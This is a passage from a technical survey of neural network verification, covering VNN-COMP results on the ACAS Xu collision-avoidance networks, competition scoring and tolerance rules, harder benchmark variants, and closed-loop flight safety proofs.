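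The two programs that split inputs did worst on this set, and MIPplanet did best. A relaxation treats the two copies separately, so its errors on them add up when they should cancel. Fixing a first-layer ReLU as active or inactive in one copy also fixes the matching ReLU in the other, because both receive the same input. Splitting an input range fixes both only in boxes that lie entirely on one side of the boundary where the two ReLUs switch.

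This set is a counterexample to the idea that the number of inputs alone determines which method is better, even though nobody would train a network like this and Bunel and colleagues say that the set may not represent real uses.

### Three limits on verification

Running time depends on the number of inputs, the number of undecided ReLUs and the width of the input region. These are easy to confuse because the first and third affect the second. If every input can move by up to ε in either direction, the input of a first-layer ReLU can move by up to

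ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the w's are its weights. The ReLU is undecided if this distance is enough to carry its input across zero. With weights of equal size, five inputs that each move by 0.1 have the same effect as 784 inputs that each move by 0.00064. Networks with many inputs often have smaller weights, which makes the contrast less extreme in practice.

The ten ACAS Xu properties have very different input regions, but they all use a network with 300 ReLUs and let four or five inputs vary. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks that change the conditions ACAS Xu holds constant and help to separate the three limits.

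VGGNet16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its properties let a single pixel change, and others let all 150,528 input values change. A pixel has at most three colour values, so a single-pixel property has fewer varying inputs than an ACAS Xu property. Input splitting therefore needs few boxes, although each one requires a pass through a huge network. If all the values can change, halving each range once would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes. In PCAMNIST, the number of ReLUs also stayed fixed, at 100, and running times rose with the number of inputs.

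**Number of undecided ReLUs.** ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs. One identity that has this effect applies to a ReLU whose input z is always positive:

z = max(0, z − t) − max(0, t − z) + t

If t lies within the range of z, one ReLU that needed no split becomes two that might. The inputs, the region and the correct answer stay the same, so any extra difficulty comes from how the network represents the function, not from the number of inputs. Li and Nguyen include ACAS Xu instances among their starting points and allow three times as long for the rewritten versions.

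In the robustness tests of the original Reluplex study, making the input region ten times wider could multiply the checking time by more than 2,400, even though the network and its five inputs stayed the same. On the MNIST networks, Bunel and colleagues also used ε, which sets the width of the region, to control difficulty. They chose larger values for the larger network because it was more robust, so its size alone did not make its properties harder to check.

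### Networks with few inputs as a class of their own

The experiments on images show that success on ACAS Xu does not transfer to every network. But many networks that control machines have few inputs, because a handful of positions, speeds and angles describes the state of the machine. For these, results on ACAS Xu may be more relevant than results on photographs. Ladner and colleagues list the size and the number of varying inputs for 25 benchmarks in the 2026 competition. Seven of them never have more than six varying inputs. The table gives a selection:

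| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Varying inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | Comparing verifiers on a special lattice structure | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| cersyve | Certifying the safety of control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| cGAN | Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
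| LSNC-ReLU | Keeping a quadrotor stable | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | About 150,000 |

Four of the seven benchmarks concern control: ACAS Xu, cersyve, LinearizeNN and LSNC-ReLU. This is evidence that ACAS Xu belongs to a real class of problems. However, a list of benchmarks cannot show how common such networks are in practice, because researchers may propose problems that their programs can handle.

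The number of parameters in a network does not reliably indicate its number of inputs. The largest cGAN network has about 5,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network but the same number of inputs. The safeNLP networks have fewer parameters than ACAS Xu and only 128 ReLUs, but they have 30 inputs, so halving each input's range once produces more than a billion boxes.

LinearizeNN and cGAN also show how a large image network can have few inputs. The LinearizeNN controller uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its developers placed an image generator in front of it. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings, and produces the corresponding camera image. A verifier can then treat the two networks as one with four inputs.

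With this reduction, a proof covers only images the generator can produce. A real camera might record glare or dirt that no setting of the four inputs reproduces. This gap does not arise for ACAS Xu because the five inputs are the actual inputs to the network.

Problems with few inputs can also be harder than most of the ACAS Xu ones. The cersyve properties must hold throughout a bounded state space, because a safety certificate that covers only part of the space is of little use. The developers of cersyve contrast this with benchmarks such as ACAS Xu, which check only part of the space. ACAS Xu property 7 is an exception because it covers the whole input space, and it was slow to settle even for ReluVal and nnenum. For problems with few inputs, an engineer may therefore learn more from property 7 than from the 84 quick proofs of properties 3 and 4.

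Several current verifiers still use input splitting. Agate, an early-stage verifier by David Shriver, combines it with plain bound propagation. CORA splits inputs and ReLUs in the same search. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones. α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on graphics processors, also uses branch and bound. On smaller networks it can switch to an encoding with yes-or-no variables, as MIPplanet does.

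PyRAT's rule is sensible when small networks have few inputs and large ones have many, as with ACAS Xu and VGGNet16. It works less well when a large network has few inputs or a small one has many. A TLL network can have 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but it has only two inputs, which a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 boxes covers. safeNLP has 30 inputs, but a rule based on size would still favour input splitting. A developer who tuned such a rule on ACAS Xu alone could not discover either problem.

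## Results of the yearly verification competition, 2020 to 2026

In the trials described so far, developers usually chose the machine, the time limit and the settings of rival programs. VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, takes most of these choices away from them. In the 2024 to 2026 editions, each team chose the settings for its own program, and the organisers ran all the programs on rented Amazon servers with the same benchmark instances and time limits.

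The competition's results are stronger evidence than a developer's own trial, because nobody has to configure a rival's program, and the organisers check the counterexamples and deduct points for wrong answers. The trials of ReluVal and nnenum were hard to interpret because they used unequal numbers of cores and borrowed settings.

### What the competition leaves open

Teams still choose their hardware. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists three servers of equal cost: one with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, one with 32 cores and a graphics processor, and one with eight cores and a different graphics processor. Equal cost is a sensible standard for users who pay for computing, but it does not separate a good method from one that happens to suit a cheap machine. The choice of hardware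 also complicates comparisons between years. PyRAT ran without a graphics processor in 2024 and 2025 and with one in 2026, so any improvement in 2026 could come from the program or from the server.

The competition does little to prevent tuning on ACAS Xu. In 2024 and 2025 teams had to commit to their settings before the organisers published the final test sets, but the ACAS Xu networks and properties have been public since 2017, so any team can practise on all of them. NNV's developers openly adapt their approach to each benchmark. The developers of NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, say it needs no tuning. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions reduce tuning.

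Some organisers are also competitors, and six of the 2026 report's nine authors belong to teams that entered programs. Anyone can check the scoring, because the organisers publish the result files and scripts, and in 2026 they also released the evaluation software. But the participants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking, so a team can vote for those that suit its program.

### The rules for ACAS Xu in 2026

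The 2026 set has 186 instances, because it checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Each instance has a time limit of 116 seconds, which keeps the total just under the six hours that the rules allow for a benchmark. A program that needs three minutes to solve an instance therefore gets the same result as one that would never solve it.

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores zero. If a program guesses with a probability p of being right, it gains on average only when

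10p − 150(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must exceed 15/16, or about 94%.

Programs have earned no points for speed since 2024, so an answer after 115 seconds earns as many points as one after a third of a second. For each benchmark, the organisers divide each program's points by the highest total and multiply by 100. ACAS Xu, with 186 instances, therefore carries the same weight in the overall ranking as cersyve, with 12.

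### From one program to nine

In 2020, nnenum led on ACAS Xu in the first competition. In its developers' own trial that year, it was the only program to settle all 180 instances of properties 1 to 4 within ten minutes each. By 2026, three programs settled all 186 instances within 116 seconds each, and nine of the 13 entrants settled more than 95%.

| Program | Proofs (of 139) | Counterexamples (of 47) | Wrong answers | Points | Solved |
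|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 | 100% |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 | 1,840 | 98.9% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 | 1,830 | 98.4% |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 0 | 1,790 | 96.2% |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 0 | 1,770 | 95.2% |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 | 1,680 | 98.4% |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 | 1,570 | 84.4% |
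| ACT | 132 | 46 | 3 | 1,330 | 95.7% |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 0 | 1,180 | 63.4% |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 | 920 | 49.5% |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 | −6,050 | 45.7% |

NNV, an older program, settled 90 of 180 instances in its exact mode in the 2020 trial, with ten minutes allowed for each. In 2026 it settled 177 of 186, with less than two minutes for each. Some of that gain comes from a different machine, and some from a search for counterexamples that NNV now runs before it attempts a proof.

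Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also entered nnenum, built a new verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It came second overall and got full marks on the ACAS Xu networks, which were at the limit of the field in 2017.

ACAS Xu no longer distinguishes between the best programs. The top three are tied on points, and a shorter time limit would hardly separate them, because PyRAT's slowest answer took 25.4 seconds and Vibecheck's took 18.1. The benchmark still reveals differences among lower-ranked programs. n2v, a Python successor to NNV, solved less than two-thirds of the instances, and Agate, which uses plain bound propagation with input splitting, proved fewer than two-thirds of the true properties.

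A full score on ACAS Xu is also a poor guide to how a tool will perform on other problems. Of 60 hard instances on robust image classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16. The tools also differed on the much smaller LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which has six inputs and 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of its instances, while PyRAT solved eight, all by counterexample.

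A tool can also rank low overall and still do well on ACAS Xu. nnenum came fourth overall in 2024, sixth in 2025 and eleventh in 2026, when it still settled 98.4% of the ACAS Xu instances. Its overall rank fell partly because it did not enter some benchmarks, as the main ranking grew from 12 benchmarks in 2024 to 24 in 2026.

Ranking the tools by running time gives yet another order. The published times, which apparently exclude start-up, have a median of about 0.25 seconds for nnenum, 1.2 for PyRAT, 3.2 for Vibecheck and 11 for NeuralSAT. nnenum used no graphics processor and was still faster than two of the three winners on a typical instance, but it was several times slower than they were on the hardest proofs.

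### The instances that stayed hard

The results list the instances by number. Their answers match those from earlier trials if the numbering runs through the properties in turn and, within each of the first four, through the networks from N(1,1) to N(5,9). On that reading, these were among the instances that the fewest programs settled (times in seconds):

| Instance | Property holds? | Programs that settled it | PyRAT | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | nnenum |
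|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2 on N(3,3) | Yes | 5 of 13 | 13.1 | 18.1 | 43.0 | 67.0 |
| Property 6 on N(1,1) | Yes | 5 of 13 | 10.3 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 36.4 |
| Property 2 on N(4,2) | Yes | 6 of 13 | 25.4 | 8.1 | 14.3 | 67.9 |
| Property 3 on N(1,1) | Yes | 6 of 13 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 13.1 | 2.4 |
| Property 7 on N(1,9) | No | 6 of 13 | 1.8 | 1.5 | – | – |

Property 3 on N(1,1) has an unusually large number of linear pieces for such a small region, which may explain its place on this list. Property 6 is a more surprising entry, because Neurify had settled it in 1.5 seconds in 2018.

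Results on property 7 have changed the most. Earlier programs took minutes or hours to settle it, or failed to, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN found a violation in 0.37 seconds. The short time suggests that the program searched directly for bad inputs without first working through the safe parts of the region. Finding the violation is still not trivial, since seven of the 13 programs missed it, including two that rely heavily on direct search.

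The competition results also resolve the earlier disagreement over property 2 on N(4,2) and N(5,3). Six programs now prove the property for N(4,2), and all three leading programs found counterexamples for N(5,3) that passed the organisers' check, so nnenum's 2020 answers were correct for both networks.

### What a simple program can do

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple to show how much of each benchmark a program can solve with standard techniques and no splitting. It works in two stages:

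1. It searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent. Starting from an input in the region, it repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and moves back to the nearest permitted input whenever a step leaves the region.
2. If the search fails, it computes bounds with CROWN, which encloses each undecided ReLU between two lines much as Neurify does. If these bounds are too loose, it uses α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten them.

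SuperSimple returns "unknown" if the property is still undecided. It settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances on a server without a graphics processor.

SuperSimple's 54 proofs were all of properties 3 and 4, on 25 and 29 networks respectively. HyPro, using a single approximate set, had proved them on a similar number, 29 and 32. SuperSimple did not prove property 1 on any of the 45 networks. Very loose bounds are evidently not enough to prove that property over the whole region at once, although Neurify's speed on it had suggested that the margin was wide enough for them.

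Kaulen regards a benchmark as largely solved, and of limited value for measuring progress, if his program SuperSimple can settle almost all of it. MalBeWare, a malware classification benchmark, fits this description because SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances. ACAS Xu does not, because about half of its instances still require splitting or a better search for counterexamples. It therefore remains a useful first test for a new verifier, but it no longer measures progress among the leading programs, which all have both techniques.

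### Wrong answers and lucky ones

The 13 programs gave 50 wrong answers on ACAS Xu, 46 of them from Agate. Agate returned invalid counterexamples for 46 of the 47 false properties and finished with −6,050 points; with valid ones it would have had 1,310. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes this poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, gave three wrong answers. It reported violations of properties 5, 9 and 10, which all hold. Each of these properties can fail in any of four ways. ACT made no errors on properties 1 to 4. This suggests a fault in how it handled the alternatives, though three cases are too few to establish that.

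nnenum's single penalty came on property 2 for N(1,5), where seven other programs found valid counterexamples. The report counts false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples under one heading, so it is unclear which kind of error nnenum made. The penalty put it behind Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, and NNV, although it had solved more instances than either. Below the top five, one disputed instance can thus matter more than several solved ones.

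A wrong proof is harder to detect than a wrong counterexample. When programs give different answers, the organisers require an input from the program that reported a violation, and they run the network on that input. If no program finds a violating input, every program that reports that the property holds earns ten points, whether or not it has proved it.

SobolBox samples the network at points spread evenly over the input region, then searches from the most promising points for the highest and lowest outputs. If none of the extremes it finds violates the property, it may report that the property holds. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox gave 115 such answers without proving any of them. All were correct and they earned 1,150 of its 1,570 points. It finished ahead of n2v. On the cGAN benchmark, the same approach gave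 two wrong answers, and SobolBox scored zero.

NNV, CORA and the three leaders each found all 47 counterexamples. A program with an equally good search could declare every remaining property true and receive full marks without any method of proof. The score alone cannot rule this out, but no leading entrant is known to do it, and each of the 139 true properties has at least five independent claims in its favour.

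Ladner and colleagues list requiring checkable proofs as a long-term goal. This requirement would probably make ACAS Xu difficult again, because the proof-producing version of Marabou could not finish all the proofs for properties 1 to 4, even with five hours for each.

### When a tolerance changes the answer

Rounding can make a counterexample valid on one machine but not on another. In single precision, which many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, while subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1. Machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore compute slightly different scores, which may change whether an input close to the boundary violates a property.

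Earlier editions dealt with this by allowing a small error in the conditions that a counterexample has to meet. The allowance can turn a true property into a violated one. Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes the absolute value of x, and let x range from 0.5 to 1. The property is that y stays above 0.49995, and it holds, since y is never less than 0.5. Now suppose the checker permits an error of 0.0001:

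- At x = 0.5, y is 0.5. A violation requires y to be at most 0.49995, but the checker accepts anything up to 0.50005, so this input passes.
- At x = 0.4999, y is 0.4999, which is a real violation of the output condition. The input lies outside the region, but by no more than the permitted error, so it passes too.

One program could prove the property while another submitted either of these inputs as a counterexample, and the organisers would have to accept both answers. In ACAS Xu, a tolerance on the inputs could even add a dimension to the set of inputs being checked, because it would let the intruder's heading vary in property 4, which fixes it at exactly zero.

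Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs had been valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore calculated the results twice, once with a small tolerance and once with none. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the only change in the ranking was that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

For 2026 the organisers wrote a stricter rule. The input must lie in the region exactly, so x = 0.4999 no longer counts. They then run the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX networks, and compare its output with the original condition. They ignore any outputs that the verifier itself has recorded. (Brix and colleagues had also published an alternative ranking for 2024 that penalised missing or incorrect outputs.)

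If the output meets the condition exactly, the counterexample is correct and any program that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, as at x = 0.5, the program that reported the counterexample still earns its ten points, but programs that claimed a proof are not penalized. Both sides can therefore receive full points, which protects correct proofs but also rewards some incorrect counterexamples.

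The check still depends somewhat on hardware, because it runs on the processor of whichever server the team has chosen. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also involves rounding, and that an input very close to the boundary could still change category.

### Harder versions of the same networks

Two groups of newer benchmarks are meant to make ACAS Xu more useful. One comes from Relusplitter, the program that adds undecided ReLUs to a network without changing its function. Li and Nguyen created it because they considered many existing instances either too easy or too hard to show differences between modern verifiers.

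The rewriting makes verification harder because it forces a verifier to approximate. Suppose the input z of a ReLU always lies between 2 and 6, so that the ReLU simply returns z. After rewriting, it might become

max(0, z − 4) − max(0, 4 − z) + 4

Both new ReLUs are undecided. At z = 4 the expression equals 4, but a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately can only bound each ReLU's output between 0 and 1 at that point, and so can only bound the result between 3 and 5. This error was not present in the original network, and it carries into every later layer.

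The 2026 set has 120 instances, some original and some rewritten. It combines ACAS Xu with three sets of image networks.

| Program | ACAS Xu | Relusplitter |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100% | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 100% | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 98.4% | 90.0% |
| ACT | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| PyRAT | 100% | 78.3% |
| Bright | 96.2% | 68.3% |
| NNV | 95.2% | 47.5% |
| SuperSimple | 49.5% | 43.3% |
| n2v | 63.4% | 27.5% |

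The programs' scores differ much more on Relusplitter than on ACAS Xu, and the set separates PyRAT from the other two leaders. The published totals combine the ACAS Xu and image instances, so the lower scores may be due as much to the larger number of inputs as to the extra undecided ReLUs. Two programs already solve every instance, so Relusplitter, like ACAS Xu, leaves the best programs no room to improve their scores, at least at the difficulty chosen for 2026.

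### New questions about the same networks

The isomorphic and monotonic ACAS Xu sets, both new in 2026, contain properties that involve two networks, or the same network applied to two inputs. An ordinary ACAS Xu property concerns one network and one input at a time. Both new sets exist only in version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which can describe these properties as well as ordinary ones. Each set has 50 instances, with about 100 seconds allowed for each instance.

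Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of the two sets when they published their report, so their exact contents are uncertain. Going by the usual meaning of the word, a monotonicity property takes two inputs, x and x′, that differ in a chosen direction, and requires the output to change in a matching direction:

if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

A verifier has to consider both inputs together. With two copies of an ACAS Xu network, that means 600 ReLUs and up to ten varying input variables. Input splitting had been practical because a single copy has only five. Katz and colleagues faced the same doubling with global robustness in 2017 and could prove it only for small networks.

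The isomorphic set probably asks whether two networks behave alike, for example whether their scores stay within a small distance ε of each other on every input in a region:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

Here both networks receive the same input, so at most five inputs would still vary, but there would again be about 600 ReLUs. A verifier that bounds f and g separately and then subtracts the bounds loses the relation between the two outputs, as with the twin networks that Bunel and colleagues built. PyRAT's developers credit their success on such properties to a version of zonotopes that tracks these relations.

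| Program | Isomorphic: proofs | Isomorphic: counterexamples | Isomorphic: solved | Monotonic: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 32 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| NNV | – | – | – | 50 of 50 |

All 50 monotonic properties are false, and four of the five programs found a counterexample to every one. The set therefore tests only how well programs find violations, not whether they could prove such a property with ten varying inputs.

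The isomorphic set is more informative because it separates the three programs that tie on the ordinary benchmark, without using larger networks. PyRAT proved more of the properties than Vibecheck but found none of the four violations. Only four programs have results on this set, which may reflect limited support for the new format more than weakness in verification.

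## Whether the verified properties make the aircraft safe

Each of the ten properties concerns one network's response to one input, whereas a flight involves a long sequence of responses. Every second, the system gives an advisory, both aircraft move, and the next state goes to a network chosen partly by the previous advisory. If the aircraft are at the same height, the system switches among the five networks for τ = 0, N(1,1) to N(5,1). The networks and the moving aircraft together form a closed loop, which is safe if there is never a near mid-air collision, defined as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

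A network can satisfy a property and still fail to prevent a near collision. Property 3, for example, forbids COC when the aircraft are less than a second from meeting head-on. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees (0.0524 radians) per second moves the ownship sideways by about

½ · 980 · 0.0524 · 0.93² ≈ 22 feet

If the aircraft are at the same height, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. Property 3 also doesn't require successive advisories to be consistent. A system that alternated between weak left and weak right would satisfy it by never advising COC, but the ownship would stay close to its original course.

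### One encounter, second by second

Bak and Tran published an encounter in which the advisories cause a collision. Both aircraft fly at the same height, the ownship at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100. The intruder starts behind the ownship and to its left, and flies straight. If the ownship also flew straight, the intruder would cross behind it and the two would pass about 4,260 feet apart. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published positions.

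| Time (s) | Distance (ft) | Angle to intruder | Advisory | Closest approach if the ownship now flew straight (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | 165° left | COC | 4,260 |
| 7 | 54,540 | 166° left | Weak right | 4,260 |
| 17 | 44,683 | 179° right | Weak right | 2,800 |
| 29 | 32,849 | 160° right | Weak right | 1,400 |
| 39 | 22,887 | 144° right | Weak right | 650 |
| 54 | 7,604 | 120° right | Strong right | 170 |
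| 61 | 254 | 77° right | Strong right | – |

At seven seconds, a right turn looks reasonable because the intruder is behind on the left. Ten seconds later, the ownship has turned so far that the intruder is behind on the right, but the system keeps advising right turns. These take the ownship back into a path it had already cleared. N(3,1), the network used when the previous advisory was weak right, produces most of the advisories, and the networks' bias towards repeating the last advisory may have contributed.

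All ten properties could hold and this collision would still happen, because none of them applies at any moment of this flight. Properties 1 to 4 require an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second, property 5 requires a much slower intruder, and property 6 requires an intruder flying in nearly the opposite direction. Properties 7 to 10 concern networks for aircraft that are still vertically separated.

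### Proofs about whole flights

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, showed how to extend a proof from single advisories to a flight. They used HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu. It has 40 networks, each with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. The ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. The method has four steps:

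1. Divide the possible states into small cells.
2. Use ReluVal to find every advisory that each network could give somewhere in each cell.
3. Start with every cell at τ = 80 seconds, and mark all the cells that the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories.
4. Repeat step 3 until it marks a near collision or the set of marked cells stops changing.

With 74.1 million cells, the second step took 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours. The set stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation, and the intruder could never come closer than 1,046 feet.

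This proof assumes exact turn rates, and it failed when that assumption was relaxed even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks on a table with a smaller penalty for advisories, which made the system turn earlier and more often. The new networks were provably safe even when turn rates varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second. The method could not prove safety for aircraft of equal speed, or with position errors of up to 5%. With those position errors, the networks could give both strong left and strong right advisories in many cells, so the method could not rule out endless reversals. The method overestimates what the aircraft can reach, so these failures do not show that a collision would occur.

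*Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) proposed ten closed-loop tests for the original networks. Each is an encounter on a collision course, such as two aircraft flying head-on at 600 feet per second from 120,000 feet apart. The aircraft stay at the same height, so the tests involve only five of the 45 networks. Speeds are constant, the intruder flies straight, and the system gives an advisory every two seconds instead of every second.

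*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, the journal version, extended the team's results by letting the ownship start anywhere within 5,000 feet of a given point in one direction and 200 feet in the other. NNV and nnenum both proved all ten encounters safe, taking an average of 39 hours and 172 seconds respectively. The proofs cover ten combinations of speed and direction, and the team did not intend them to cover every possible encounter. The intruder is at most about three times as fast as the ownship in all ten.

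The journal version also shows that a single advisory can change the aircraft's path. In two of the ten encounters, NNV and nnenum calculated slightly different movements, which led to different advisories at one step and different paths from then on. In one of them, the ownship's sideways position differed between the tools by an average of 243 feet.

### The collisions that Bak and Tran found

Bak and Tran set out to prove the system safe at every speed and angle in the networks' range. They rounded each state to a grid before running the network, which turned an infinite set of inputs into a finite one. They then worked backwards from near collisions, one second at a time, to see whether any path led back to an intruder outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. This method only runs the networks, so the number of ReLUs hardly matters.

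The search covered 1,267,200 groups of near-collision states and usually found a path within a minute. Because the rounding could have caused the collision, Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks. These four still ended in near collisions:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final distance (ft) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but too late |
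| 114 | 1,100 | 254 | The ownship turns back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 499 | The ownship keeps turning right as the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| 111 | 390 | 471 | After 86 seconds of weak left, the advisory changes to strong right |

In the last encounter, the change comes as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

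The other three encounters need an extremely fast intruder. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, give 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, as the highest ground speed in the standards for ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. All three intruders exceed that speed, although they are within the networks' range of up to 1,200 feet per second. The slower intruder is within the standards' limit, so that encounter can't be discounted as too fast.

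Such collisions are also rare. In random simulations, Bak and Tran found about 17 in every 1.5 million encounters when both aircraft were at the same height, and 0.07 when their heights were converging. These figures do not estimate the risk in real airspace, because the simulations drew every speed and angle with equal probability. However, the simulations also favoured the system by assuming that its sensors were perfect, the ownship obeyed instantly, and the intruder never turned.

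The collisions involved the early prototype, not the deployed system, which uses certified tables and can also advise climbs and descents. Bak and Tran did not rerun the encounters with a table, so it is unclear whether the original policy or its compression into networks caused the collisions.

They proved safety for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version that rounds its inputs. That proof took 32 minutes. They also proved that version safe at HorizontalCAS's two fixed speeds. The earlier proofs and the new collisions don't contradict each other, because they concern different encounters.

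In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) divided the problem into eight benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The easiest varies only the intruder's starting position, and the hardest varies its position, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. They ran a million simulations of each benchmark. On the hardest, the collision rate was 0.0008% when the intruder flew in a straight line at the same height as the other aircraft. When the intruder kept turning, the rate rose to between 0.04% and 0.06%, depending on the turn.

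Sheikhi and Bak consider full verification of the hardest benchmark out of reach for current tools. With the aircraft at equal height, however, no tool could prove it safe, because simulations had already found collisions. The useful goal in that case is to find which speeds and angles are safe. With the aircraft converging in height, a million simulations of the hardest benchmark found no collision, although Bak and Tran had already found one.

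### How closely the networks follow the table

A network could also be unsafe because it copies its table badly. For each previous advisory, Boniol and colleagues compared one network with the operational table, separating the states in which the table advises COC from those in which it advises a turn.

| Previous advisory | Agreement where the table advises COC | Agreement where it advises a turn |
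|---|---|---|
| COC | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| Weak left | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| Weak right | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| Strong left | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| Strong right | 98.22% | 59.87% |

An overall average would hide this weakness because COC is the right advisory in most states. If COC were right in 90% of states, the first network would agree with the table about 94% of the time, even though it is wrong in more than 40% of the states that need a turn.

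These figures probably overstate the error caused by compression. The designers trained the networks on an older, smaller table, so some of the disagreement may reflect later changes to the table. The comparison also counts confusing weak right with strong right as an error, the same as confusing left with right. The figures are good evidence that the networks do not reproduce the current system, but weaker evidence of how well they learned the older table.

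Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables and reported that several did not hold. Much of the conflict they describe with the network results arises because they applied properties to previous advisories for which nobody had claimed them. Property 5, for example, fails when the previous advisory is weak right or strong right, but Katz and colleagues had proved it only for COC. The results for properties 1 and 2 are hard to interpret because these properties concern scores, which the compressed tables do not contain.

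Properties 7 and 8 both hold on the table for the relevant previous advisory but fail on the networks. If the old table agreed with the new one on these properties, compressing the table into networks introduced both faults.

### Decision diagrams instead of networks

Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the networks with binary decision diagrams, which reproduce every advisory in the table exactly. A binary decision diagram tests a series of yes-or-no conditions and merges any branches that continue identically. For example, suppose a rule is true when y is true and at least one of x and z is true. If the diagram tests y first and y is false, the rule is false and no more tests are needed. If y is true, the diagram tests x, and then tests z only if x is false.

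For ACAS Xu, each question concerns one of the 30 binary digits that identify a state. Large regions of the table share the same advisory, so many branches merge. The diagram's size also depends on the order of the questions. For a previous advisory of strong right, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. That order put the questions about τ last, which suggests that τ has relatively little influence on the advisory. Boniol and colleagues therefore doubt that dividing the networks by τ was the best choice.

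The five diagrams take up about 12 MB in total, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables and roughly 2.5 MB for the networks. The diagrams' total is well below the 120 MB that the networks' designers had considered acceptable. On a BeagleBone Green, a small embedded computer, a diagram took an average of 7.4 microseconds to give an advisory, compared with 514 microseconds for a network.

This is a strong argument against using the networks to choose an advisory for a single intruder. The argument is weaker for the complete system, which needs the scores to combine advice about several intruders. The diagrams store only the best advisory, and Boniol and colleagues expect that adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger.

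### Networks with a fallback table

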